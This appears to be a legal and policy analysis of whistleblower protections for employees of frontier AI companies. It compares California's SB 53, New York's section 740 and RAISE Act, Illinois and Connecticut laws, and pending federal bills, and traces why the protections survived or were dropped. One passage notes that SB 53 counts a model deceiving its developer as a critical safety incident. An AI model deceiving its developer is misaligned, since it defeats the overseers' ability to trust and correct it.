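CalChamber's more serious worry is about research, because people developing new technology may disagree a great deal about what counts as a risk. Two competent evaluators can read the same test result and reach opposite conclusions. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard may protect the one who raises the alarm, but the company can't know in advance which warnings a court will consider reasonable. A cautious company would therefore avoid punishing anyone who goes to the authorities, even when it thinks the warning is baseless. Employers would consider this a drawback of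 the law, although its supporters would consider it a success.

CalChamber also wanted the ban on misleading safety claims to cover only intentional or reckless ones. This would have limited what employees could report, because they would have needed grounds to think that the company had lied or been reckless. Wiener chose a narrower good-faith exception, which still lets employees report a careless claim if the carelessness was unreasonable.

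The July draft counted contractors who worked on catastrophic risk as "employees". CalChamber feared that this would lead to misclassification disputes, in which contractors claim the wages and benefits that the law guarantees to employees. Its July letter suggested protecting a "covered person" instead, defined to include both employees and contractors. Wiener chose the term "covered employee" and left contractors out, which gave the companies more on this point than the letter had asked for.

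**Trade secrets and security.** The groups wrote a good deal about security, nearly all of it about documents that companies would have to publish or send to the state. CalChamber compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its camera locations online. Its only comment about employees was that abuse of the protections could affect a developer's "trade secrets, intellectual property, and reputation".

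The security argument could still apply to an employee's report, which might describe a weakness the company has not yet fixed. Supporters could reply that SB 53 does not protect leaks to the press and keeps employees' reports out of public records. These rules limit deliberate disclosure but would not stop a hacker who broke into the attorney general's files. Harm to a company's reputation is a weaker objection, since the company has little claim to be protected from an accurate report to the authorities.

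**Unfounded claims.** CalChamber thought even a rule limited to people who work on risk could protect "a potentially large group", including anyone involved in trust and safety or testing. It seems to have misread the July draft, which applied that limit only to contractors and advisers.

In its two letters, as the committee reprinted them, CalChamber did not estimate how many unfounded claims to expect or give an example of abuse in another industry. It also did not mention the provision that might burden a company most when an employee's claim is weak, which allows a judge to order the company to reinstate a dismissed employee before trial.

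Supporters had no figures either. At the 11 September hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters (2025), Wiener told legislators that employees who see something dangerous should be able to speak up without fear of retribution. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, described the employees likely to come forward as "good actors". CalChamber's representative, Ronak Daylami, referred the committee to her group's letter, and the other trade groups endorsed her comments. Nobody discussed how often employees abuse whistleblower laws. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

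### New York's general law

New York's whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740, is the best example of a general law that might be enough to protect AI employees. It applies to private employers of every size and in every industry. After legislators removed the employee section from the RAISE Act, the San Francisco Public Press reported that the state would rely on its existing whistleblower law instead.

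New York's general whistleblower law would have been a poor example for employers to cite before 2022. It then protected an employee only if the employer had actually broken a law and the violation endangered public health or safety. A separate provision covered health care fraud. An employee who made a reasonable mistake about the law had no claim. Governor Hochul signed a thorough revision in October 2021, and it took effect in January 2022.

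New York's section 740 now protects employees who report an activity, policy or practice of their employer that they reasonably believe either violates a law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It therefore covers reports of dangers that break no law, which California's section 1102.5 does not. It also protects employees who threaten to report the activity, object to it or refuse to take part in it.

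Section 740 sets no minimum number of casualties. A model that could help someone poison a single restaurant's customers might qualify, although it would fall far short of catastrophic risk under SB 53. The danger still has to be specific, so an engineer who thinks all advanced AI threatens humanity would struggle to bring a claim on that basis alone. The danger also has to affect health or safety, and in *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), New York's highest court held that fraudulent billing did not. A report of a purely financial disaster would therefore be protected only if the disaster involved a violation of law. SB 53's protection for reports of danger probably does not cover it either.

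The 2021 revision defined "employee" to include former employees and individuals working as independent contractors who are not themselves employers. The law covers people in any job and expressly applies whether or not the report was part of the employee's duties, so a company can't defeat a safety evaluator's claim by arguing that reporting problems was part of the job.

Some outside testers may still lack protection, because section 740 covers reports about "the employer". A freelance red-teamer working directly for an AI company can treat that company as the employer. But a testing firm's employee would be reporting a danger that comes from the firm's client. If the client complained and the firm dismissed the tester, section 740 might not apply.

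**Telling the employer first.** Employees can report to a supervisor or to a public body, a term that includes legislators, courts, police and government agencies at every level. Before going to a public body, however, they must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. There are five exceptions:

- The danger to public health or safety is imminent and serious.
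- The employee reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence.
- The activity could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a child.
- The employee reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone.
- The employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

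The last exception would probably help many AI employees, because executives have often seen the test results already. But an employee who relies on it may have to prove in court what the supervisor knew. A written warning is safer, though it identifies the employee to the company before any regulator hears about the problem. SB 53 lets covered employees go straight to the attorney general.

An employee has two years from the retaliation to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order the employer to reinstate the employee or to pay future lost earnings instead. It can also award lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", which might include equity, along with legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully, maliciously or wantonly. SB 53 left the question of damages open, and this list settles it.

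Section 740 also lets a court order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the employee's lawsuit had no basis in law or fact. SB 53 has no such rule. CalChamber wrote in July that it was still exploring ways to prevent abuse, and a similar rule would have been an obvious proposal, though it might also discourage employees with genuine but uncertain cases.

### The two laws compared

| Question | New York, section 740 | California, SB 53 |
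|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees in any job, former employees, individual contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Which dangers can they report? | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Is there a casualty threshold? | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
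| Which violations? | Any law, rule or regulation | SB 53's transparency rules |
| Who can receive the report? | Supervisors; almost any public body | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| Must they tell the employer first? | Usually, before going to a public body | No |
| Does it ban contracts that block reports? | Not expressly | Yes |
| Must the company run an anonymous channel? | No | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
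| Must directors see the reports? | No | Quarterly, at large frontier developers |
| What must the employer prove? | That it acted for other reasons | The same, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Can the employee win lost pay? | Yes | Probably, but the law does not list it |
| How long is there to sue? | Two years | No specific limit; probably three years under general law |

SB 53's column leaves out section 1102.5, which any California employee can still use to report a violation of law.

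Suppose the four people in the earlier worked case had worked in New York when they warned the attorney general about the model that could help with a pathogen. In California, only the evaluator had clear protection if the company had broken no law. In New York, the evaluator, the product engineer and the self-employed contractor would all have good claims, provided they had told a supervisor or an exception applied. The former employee would have a reasonable claim, because Section 740 forbids employers to "penalize" former employees and barring someone from a share sale looks like a penalty, although the statute's examples concern a former employee's job prospects. Lowering the casualty estimate from 60 to 40 would make little difference to these claims.

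New York's law would help less before anyone made a report. None of the four would have a right to an anonymous channel, and a warning to a middle manager might never reach the board. Section 740 also does not expressly invalidate agreements that forbid employees to contact the authorities, so the threat of a lawsuit could still keep some of them from reporting.

The difference in the employer's burden of proof could also decide a close case, such as one in which an evaluator missed deadlines and also reported a danger. Section 740 allows the employer the defence that the dismissal was based on other grounds, and does not require clear and convincing evidence.

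### Whether a California employee can use New York's law

Most of the employees who signed the "right to warn" letter had worked in California, so New York's broader law, Section 740, matters less to them if it does not apply outside the state. The section does not specify where an employee has to work. New York courts generally presume that the state's statutes do not apply to events elsewhere, and two decisions on discrimination law suggest how they would approach the question.

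In *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), a manager who lived in Georgia and worked in Atlanta sued over his dismissal, which he said executives had decided on in New York. New York's highest court held that he could not sue under the state or city discrimination laws because the decision had not affected him in New York. In *Syeed v. Bloomberg L.P.* (2024), the same court held that people living outside New York could sue if an employer had discriminated against them by refusing them a job based there.

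A court would probably apply similar reasoning to section 740, so the most important facts are where the employee works and where the retaliation takes effect. A researcher who lives and works in San Francisco would probably have no claim under New York law, even if the company has a New York office, sells its model there and files reports under the RAISE Act. Under *Hoffman*, this would be true even if a manager in New York decided to fire the researcher. An evaluator based in the company's New York office should be able to use section 740 even though the headquarters are in California.

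The difficult cases involve employees with ties to both states. Someone who splits the week between offices in each could argue for either law. A San Francisco employee who lost an imminent transfer to New York after making a report could rely on *Syeed*. A contract that chooses New York law might help, but courts often hold that such a clause does not extend a statute beyond its territorial limits.

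### How far the claim holds in each state

In California, the employers' claim is wrong about employees who want to report a danger that breaks no law. Before SB 53, neither section 1102.5 nor the other two laws that CalChamber named protected them. The claim is largely right about employees who report violations, including violations of SB 53 itself, though SB 53 adds an anonymous reporting channel and a ban on contracts that prevent reporting.

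The employers' claim is much stronger in New York. Section 740 protects more people than SB 53 does, covers a wider range of reports, and offers clearer compensation. Removing the RAISE Act's employee section therefore took less from New York employees than it might seem. The original section would have let them go to the attorney general without telling a supervisor first, but its penalty of up to $10,000 was no larger than the one already available under section 740. Neither section would have given them an anonymous reporting channel.

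California could also address CalChamber's complaint about a law for "just one industry" by adding New York's wording on public danger to section 1102.5, so that every employer in the state faced the same rule. CalChamber did not propose this in either letter. It represents employers in many industries, so it would probably have liked that law even less than SB 53.

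## The whistleblower advocates' case that California's protection is too narrow

Many whistleblower advocates thought SB 53 did too little for employees, and some had backed an earlier, broader draft. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a non-profit that represents tech industry whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that narrowing the group of eligible whistleblowers threatened transparency in an industry with few rules. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections and found the final text disappointing.

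LawAI is milder and calls SB 53's employee provisions a "partial success". Its ideal law would let people report any reasonable risk and would protect everyone able to spot one, including those who help a government investigation. It would also equip officials to investigate and impose real consequences on companies that broke the rules. LawAI thinks SB 53 partly achieves each of these goals, and gives most credit to the new transparency duties because any employee can now report a breach of them.

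### Who counts as a covered employee

Only "covered employees" are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, and it is unclear how broadly a court would read that term. Employees have to guess whether they are covered before reporting, because a court would decide only after the company had retaliated. A cautious engineer may therefore stay silent even if a court would have protected them.

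Some critics make the protection sound narrower than it is. Luskin lists three kinds of critical safety incident, all involving actual harm, and objects that employees should not have to wait for such events. She omits the fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, which requires no injury. More importantly, the list only determines which jobs qualify for protection, so someone whose job is to prevent these incidents can report a catastrophic risk before anyone gets hurt. The San Francisco Public Press was therefore wrong to write, in a comparison with other industries' laws, that SB 53 offers no protection before harm occurs.

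The best reply to the critics is that every California employee can report a violation of law, including a false safety claim or a broken promise in a company's published framework. LawAI also sees an advantage in the limit, since the people responsible for handling safety incidents are often the best judges of a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

That is a good argument about biology, where an untrained employee could easily misread a test, but it is weaker for other dangers. Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced models. An engineer without security duties who noticed a similar weakness today would need to find a violation to report, such as a broken promise about access controls. This objection still holds, though a generous court ruling could remove much of the problem. Wiener told the Public Press in November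 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

### More than 50 casualties in a single incident

LawAI calls the casualty threshold unprecedented and worries that it will discourage reporting, because nobody can calculate exactly how much harm a new model might do. It contrasts SB 53 with New York's general law, which can cover serious harm to even one person. Rosenberg said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a problem would cause enough damage.

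Her description is too strong, since an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. But the employee needs grounds to believe that the harm could exceed the threshold, that it could happen in one of the listed ways, and that a single incident could cause it. A company's lawyers can challenge any of these beliefs. Luskin expects them to, because companies usually fight whistleblower cases over qualifications like these.

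The single-incident rule separates disasters from the small harms that any widely used product causes, but it can also exclude very serious dangers. LawAI gives the case of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. Suppose a model makes it much easier for amateurs to produce a poison, and a company's staff expect five unrelated attacks over a year, each harming about 20 people. Together the attacks would harm about 100 people, but the risk isn't catastrophic under SB 53 unless one of them could plausibly harm more than 50.

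LawAI adds that a cyberattack or murder directed by a human falls outside the definition, however many people it harms. This reading may be slightly too strict. The definition requires that the model act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and someone who tells an AI agent to shut down a power grid and then walks away is arguably not supervising it. But relying on that argument would be risky for an employee.

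Luskin also objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity. She points to the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but damaged people's health. The exclusion could matter because the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. California has little power over what federal agencies do, which may explain the exclusion. But forbidding a private company from firing an employee would interfere with federal work only indirectly.

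SB 53 separately requires a "specific and substantial danger", which would exclude trivial reports without any casualty figure. The threshold is therefore not needed to save the attorney general from a flood of such reports, as its supporters might claim. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read the similar phrase in federal law to require a catastrophe. The threshold mainly excludes dangers that are serious but not catastrophic, and this objection seems the hardest of all to answer.

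### Contractors and outside evaluators

The Public Press writes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, though it gives no figures. LawAI says frontier companies use contractors for safety testing and even management. A few might count as employees, but an outside organisation hired to evaluate a model cannot.

In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch criticise the last-minute removal of protection for outside evaluators. Ganz leads research on whistleblowing at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and Koch founded AIWI. They argue that outside evaluators are better placed than staff to oversee models because they don't face the same conflict of interest. But a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can ignore them and use a nondisclosure agreement to stop the evaluator from going to the board or a regulator. LawAI adds that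 evaluators have no protection from retaliation if they help a government investigation.

The replies to this objection barely weaken it. A well-known evaluation organisation might succeed in refusing to sign such an agreement, but a small one with two or three possible clients has little bargaining power. The sponsors' concern about trade secrets does not justify the omission either, because the July draft would have let evaluators report only to officials and the developer itself.

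Leaving out evaluators also puts more pressure on staff, which is Ganz and Koch's central complaint. They think SB 53 places the heaviest responsibility "on the wrong shoulders". A company must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a frontier model, but if its staff later discover a specific new danger in that model, the company usually has no duty to tell the state until someone is harmed. An employee who thinks the public should know sooner has to risk their career. Ganz and Koch would prefer California's Office of Emergency Services to demand more detailed assessments, which they believe it can do, so that fewer employees face that choice.

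### Going public and staying anonymous

SB 53 does not protect an employee who warns the public, even when the danger is imminent. Defenders of this limit usually argue that officials can investigate a report without spreading secrets. Their argument is especially persuasive for AI, because a newspaper story about a model that helps people make pathogens could attract people who want to use it to make them.

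The defence assumes that officials can act on a report, but LawAI doubts that they can when the company has broken no law. It finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal body has established jurisdiction. An employee could therefore do everything SB 53 allows and see no result. This is a convincing reason to let employees go to the press about an imminent danger that officials have failed to address, but it does not support a general right to do so.

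Employees seem to share LawAI's doubts. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of frontier company staff in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people answered, and staff who respond to a whistleblowing group may be unusually worried. They also report that the attorney general's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert, and suggest that American insiders might otherwise turn to the European Union's AI Office, which has its own whistleblowing channel. That would be risky, because SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

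The complaint about confidentiality is partly right. Luskin points out that the law expressly keeps companies' reports to the Office of Emergency Services confidential but mentions covered employees' confidentiality only in a rule about what the attorney general may publish. The attorney general's hotline does not guarantee callers confidentiality beyond the initial review. Stronger rules would help, but they could not hide who reported a test result if only five people had seen it.

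LawAI has a related worry about the anonymous reporting channel inside large companies, which the law requires only to be "reasonable". A company could give the job of running it to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom an employee might want to report.

### What retaliation costs a company

LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty for retaliation "meagre". A large frontier developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the penalty is less than 0.002% of a year's revenue.

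For other breaches of SB 53, such as failing to publish a required document, a large developer can owe up to $1 million, 100 times the penalty for retaliation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of the total, or about 17 and a half hours of revenue. Neither sum would worry a large company, but the difference is hard to justify, because a company could pay far less for punishing an employee who revealed a missing report than for failing to publish it.

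LawAI itself replies that a lawsuit could cost a company more than the penalty. Suppose a company fires an evaluator who earns $400,000 a year and takes 18 months to find a similar job. The lost pay comes to $600,000, or 60 times the penalty. If the company also took away equity worth $1.7 million, about what Kokotajlo risked, the evaluator's loss would total $2.3 million, which the company would earn back in less than two days.

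SB 53 does not expressly provide for damages, though LawAI assumes that employees can win them, and Luskin expects this omission to cause more litigation. Her claim that the law's qualifications make it "all but unusable" goes too far because, as she acknowledges, employees can claim that a dismissal violated public policy without meeting SB 53's thresholds. Executives may also fear publicity and a court order to reinstate the employee more than any payment.

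The criticism of the penalty is correct, and the $10,000 may not even be available when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law. But the uncertainty about damages probably matters more.

### The federal bill the critics prefer

Luskin and AIWI both favour Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would cover current and former employees and contractors anywhere in the AI industry. The bill sets no minimum for computing power, revenue or casualties.

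The bill protects reports of an "AI violation" or of a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An engineer who discovered the weakness Saunders described could report it as a security lapse without showing that a theft would hurt anyone.

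Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill uses the rules on proof from the aviation whistleblower law, which, like SB 53, requires clear and convincing evidence from the employer.

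An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The evaluator in the example above would receive $1.2 million for lost pay instead of $600,000. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

The 2025 text of Grassley's bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues write that the nearly identical Grassley-Coons amendment to the 2026 defence bill improves on it by adding them.

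The third proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), copies much of Grassley's text but changes what people can report.

| Question | SB 53 | Grassley's bill | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
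| Who has protection? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Which lawful dangers can they report? | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could lead to theft of advanced AI | Unclear |
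| Can they report to a member of Congress? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| What can they win? | Court orders, legal fees and probably damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
| Can the company require arbitration? | Often | No | No |

### Gaps in the federal proposals

Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals, but think none of them yet deals with every pressure that keeps AI insiders quiet. Like SB 53, Grassley's bill does not protect people who go public with their concerns. It also wouldn't require companies to run an anonymous channel or share employees' reports with company directors, so California's law would still be better for someone who wanted to raise a problem internally without giving their name.

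Another weakness in the wording about danger is that it covers reports of a company's failure to respond appropriately, so reporting the danger alone may not be enough. An evaluator who sees an alarming test result and calls a regulator the same afternoon might lose protection, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond. SB 53 does not require employees to show that the company failed to respond.

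The bill's protection for contractors would only partly cover outside evaluators. It would protect a freelance tester, and it would bar a testing organisation from punishing its own staff for making a report. But because the bill protects individuals, an AI company could probably still stop working with a testing organisation after an unwelcome finding.

The Great American AI Act draft comes closer to what Ganz and Koch want for evaluators than anything in SB 53. Large frontier developers would have to hire licensed auditors twice a year and give them access to unredacted records, systems and staff. If an auditor decided that a company's breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have seven days to refer the matter to the US attorney general.

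The draft is less helpful to employees. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes only breaches of federal law and omits the danger standard and the protection for reporting security lapses. It does add "any other lawful disclosure" covered by the whistleblower law for federal employees, and that law covers reports of substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court might decide that this gives people at private AI companies the same right, or that the borrowed provisions still apply only to federal employees. Obernolte and Trahan could settle the question by restoring Grassley's wording.

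### Effect on state law

Grassley's bill contains no clause displacing state law, so employees in California and New York would keep their existing rights and gain federal ones.

The Great American AI Act draft would prohibit states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft exempts laws of general application, common-law remedies, and state rules on what happens after a company deploys a model. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should therefore remain enforceable, since both apply to every industry.

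Section 1107.1 is at greater risk. California could argue that the section regulates how companies treat their employees, not how they develop models. A company would answer that the section applies only to businesses that train frontier models and is meant to police how they do so. The draft's definition of development includes testing a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release, which are the activities a covered employee is likely to report on. The outcome is uncertain, but reports about models already in use seem more likely to stay protected than reports about unreleased ones.

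The draft would probably also replace some of SB 53's transparency duties with federal ones. Employees could still report breaches of the federal duties under section 1102.5, which covers federal law too. But those duties would expire after three years, while the draft's whistleblower section has no expiry date. If Congress did not renew the duties, employees would still have a federal right to report violations, but that right would cover less conduct.

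### Where the proposals stand

Senator Chuck Grassley's bill has six sponsors, three from each party. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, announced that 22 groups had written to the chair of the Senate's health and labour committee in support of the bill. The bill went to that committee in May 2025 and, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, had moved no further by June 2026.

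The Congressional Record (2026) lists the Grassley-Coons amendment on 24 June as "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means that members may take it up later, not that they rejected it. In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, Cooper and Burke (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, report that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. The Great American AI Act was still a draft in August.

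The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. In December 2026 the defence bill is probably the only realistic route left, because Congress passes one every year and usually finishes it that month. If the final bill leaves out the amendment, Grassley and Coons will have to start again in the new Congress.

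## Why California kept the protection and New York did not

Legislators in California and New York both began 2025 with bills that protected AI company employees, but only California's protection became law. California's protection probably survived because SB 53 started as an employee protection bill and Wiener later narrowed that part until most of the dispute was about other issues. New York's was probably dropped because its sponsors had a much larger bill to defend and thought the state's general whistleblower law already provided the same protection. Much of this is inference, because the public records don't show who asked for the decisive amendments.

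Illinois and Connecticut both enacted protections for employees of frontier AI companies in 2026, which helps to test the possible explanations. But these cases are not independent of California's, since the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) defined catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California, and the Illinois section on employees follows SB 53 nearly clause by clause.

### What became of the other demands

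When Bores introduced the RAISE Act, he released a memo calling for safety plans, incident reports, audits, and employee protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) compares the memo with the final law, which keeps only the safety plans and incident reports. Bores and Wiener had also each proposed banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models and setting much larger fines than either state adopted.

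| Demand | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | In the July 2025 draft, from 2030; removed in September | Every year in the first bill; removed in June 2025 | Every year from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Never in the bill, though SB 1047 had one | Passed in June 2025; removed in the 2026 replacement | None |
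| Maximum fine | Cut from $10 million to $1 million | Cut from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Employee protection | Kept but narrowed | Removed in June 2025 | Close copy of California's narrowed version |

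Audit requirements failed in California and New York, the first two states to pass frontier AI laws. In New York, they had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState. Illinois adopted an audit requirement when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

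The ban on dangerous releases lasted longest in New York. The bill that the New York State Assembly passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 replacement requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessment but allows them to release the model regardless of the result.

New York's maximum fines fell in two stages. The original Assembly bill capped them at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and at 15% for later violations. The sponsors then switched to flat limits of $10 million and $30 million, which equal those percentages of $200 million in spending. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million, and then to $1 million in the final law.

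New York's sponsors gave up employee protection and audits in June 2025, while the ban and the large fines were still in the bill.

### The OpenAI scandal

The OpenAI exit agreements do not seem to explain the difference between the two states. If they had made it embarrassing to oppose employee protection, the effect should have reached New York as well as California, because the story was national news. It should also have been stronger in New York in June 2025 than in Illinois a year later. But New York's sponsors removed the section, and three days later the state Senate passed the bill 58 to 1, according to the legislative tracker PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. Illinois enacted its section more than two years after the scandal.

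CalChamber and its allies objected in writing to California's whistleblower section, and Connecticut's main business lobby later published similar objections.

A weaker version of the explanation, that the 2024 scandal discouraged companies from objecting in public, is harder to dismiss. Trade associations made the public arguments, while individual AI companies seem to have raised the subject privately. Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic and public relations harm from protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. OpenAI in particular had good reason to avoid saying this in public after the scandal. But companies often lobby quietly on subjects that have never embarrassed them, so the scandal may have made no difference. The scandal explains why employee protection got into the bills much better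 than it explains why the two states treated it differently.

### The cost to companies

Employee protection probably costs a company less than an annual audit, and far less than a ban that could stop it from selling a model it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training. If legislators under pressure from industry had chosen what to cut based on its cost to companies, they would have cut the ban, the audits and the large fines first.

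The idea that sponsors give up the most expensive requirements first fits California well, but not New York. In California, Wiener removed the audits and cut the maximum fine by 90%, but kept employee protection in a reduced form. New York's sponsors dropped employee protection, one of the cheapest requirements in their bill, six months before they gave up the most expensive one.

By the same reasoning, Illinois would be expected to protect employees without requiring audits, but its legislature adopted both. *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the measure. At least two large developers could therefore accept compulsory audits by mid-2026. This makes it less certain that audits failed elsewhere because companies found them intolerable.

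Connecticut provides the best evidence for the cost explanation because its legislature required whistleblower protections even though it asked very little of frontier developers overall. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) describes two duties for these developers under the state's SB 5: they must respect the whistleblower protections, and the large ones must also run an internal channel for reporting risks. Outside verification of AI models is only a pilot programme.

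The Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA) still objected. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), CBIA vice president Chris Davis warned of confusion and duplication because Connecticut law already protected whistleblowers. Even requirements that cost companies little attract opposition, though perhaps not enough to defeat them.

### SB 53's starting point

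SB 53 included employee protections before it included any safety or transparency duties. Removing the protections in the spring of 2025 would have left little except CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. By September the bill had many other provisions, but Wiener had been promoting it as a whistleblower bill for six months, and the full Senate had approved it in that form.

The RAISE Act, by contrast, was a full safety bill from the start. Its sponsors could delete the employee section and still have a substantial bill, which would explain why the section was easier to drop in New York than in California.

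This explanation fits Illinois less well. The employee section of SB 315 survived even though it was a small part of a broad bill and should have been easy to drop. An earlier Illinois proposal by Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, had also combined whistleblower protection with audits. Illinois legislators may have kept the section because it came with the Californian text they were copying, in which case SB 53's origins influenced Illinois indirectly.

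SB 53's two original provisions, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, both became law, while the audits, added in July, did not. This fits the idea that original provisions are more likely to survive, but these two may have been in the original bill partly because they were already acceptable. MultiState had called them among the less controversial parts of SB 1047, and Wiener may well have started with them because he expected them to survive.

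Being there first also didn't protect the wording, which Wiener narrowed heavily in September.

### Newsom's expert report

The governor's experts listed whistleblower protections among the key instruments for transparency, so it would have been awkward for Newsom to reject the ones in SB 53. But their report can't be why the bill included them, because Wiener added them in February 2025, before the experts had published even a draft.

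The report might still have helped keep the protection in the bill. But the experts also supported independent evaluation, and Wiener removed the audits less than three months after the final report came out, so their support was clearly not enough to save a provision that companies strongly disliked. There is also little sign that Newsom needed persuading to protect employees. SB 1047 had protected them too, and the long extract of his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted does not mention the employee section.

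If this explanation is right, New York's provision should have been weaker, because the experts were advising California's governor. New York did drop the section, but the final report cannot have affected that decision. The experts released it on 17 June 2025, five days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, though their draft had been public since March.

This explanation does not account for why the provision survived in Illinois. However, the findings of one bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeat the sentence from SB 53 about whistleblower protections as a key instrument of transparency, a sentence Wiener had adapted from the experts' report. Illinois legislators seem to have borrowed the experts' reasoning along with California's text.

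### Narrowing the provision

The fifth explanation is that employee protection survived because Wiener reduced it to a version opponents could accept. This explanation fits more of the states than the others do.

New York's section covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, and the sponsors deleted it without trying a narrower version. The Illinois bill *HB3506* defined employees just as broadly, but the law that passed a year later covers only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. In Connecticut, CBIA takes some credit for limiting the whistleblower provisions to frontier developers, capping the penalties and excluding private lawsuits.

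Illinois narrowed the remedies further than California had. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* lets a covered employee report to the state's emergency management agency as well as to the recipients that California allows. But it creates no private right to sue, and its fines of up to $3 million do not apply to retaliation. An employee punished for a report would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act to recover anything. These limits help explain why developers tolerated the section.

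The explanation has a problem in California, where the broad version of SB 53 had passed the Senate and an Assembly committee without a vote against it. Wiener did not obviously need to narrow the bill to get it through the legislature. One guess is that he was thinking of Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill. Another is that he was trying to win over companies such as Anthropic, which announced its support three days after the amendments.

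CalChamber and its allies objected to the new, narrower wording too. The amendments probably made the section a minor grievance in a letter that was mostly about other parts of the bill.

### The missing record of the September amendments

Better evidence about who wanted the narrower wording would help a lot to settle the question, but the San Francisco Public Press looked for it and found little.

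Its reporter asked Wiener soon after the bill passed why he had made the late amendments. He said he could not recall the details from the busy end of the session. When the reporter asked his office which people and organisations were involved, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". Three senior members of his staff did not respond to further emails.

The California legislature does not publish who proposes changes to a bill, so the Public Press requested records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and organisations had sent to other committees. It released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that permits but does not require the legislature to withhold such records.

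Wiener's staff acknowledged that he had talks with TechNet before the vote, and his spokesman said that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Politico had reported in July that Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking how to improve the bill, which is normal for a legislator. None of this shows that TechNet or Anthropic requested the narrower definition of a covered employee.

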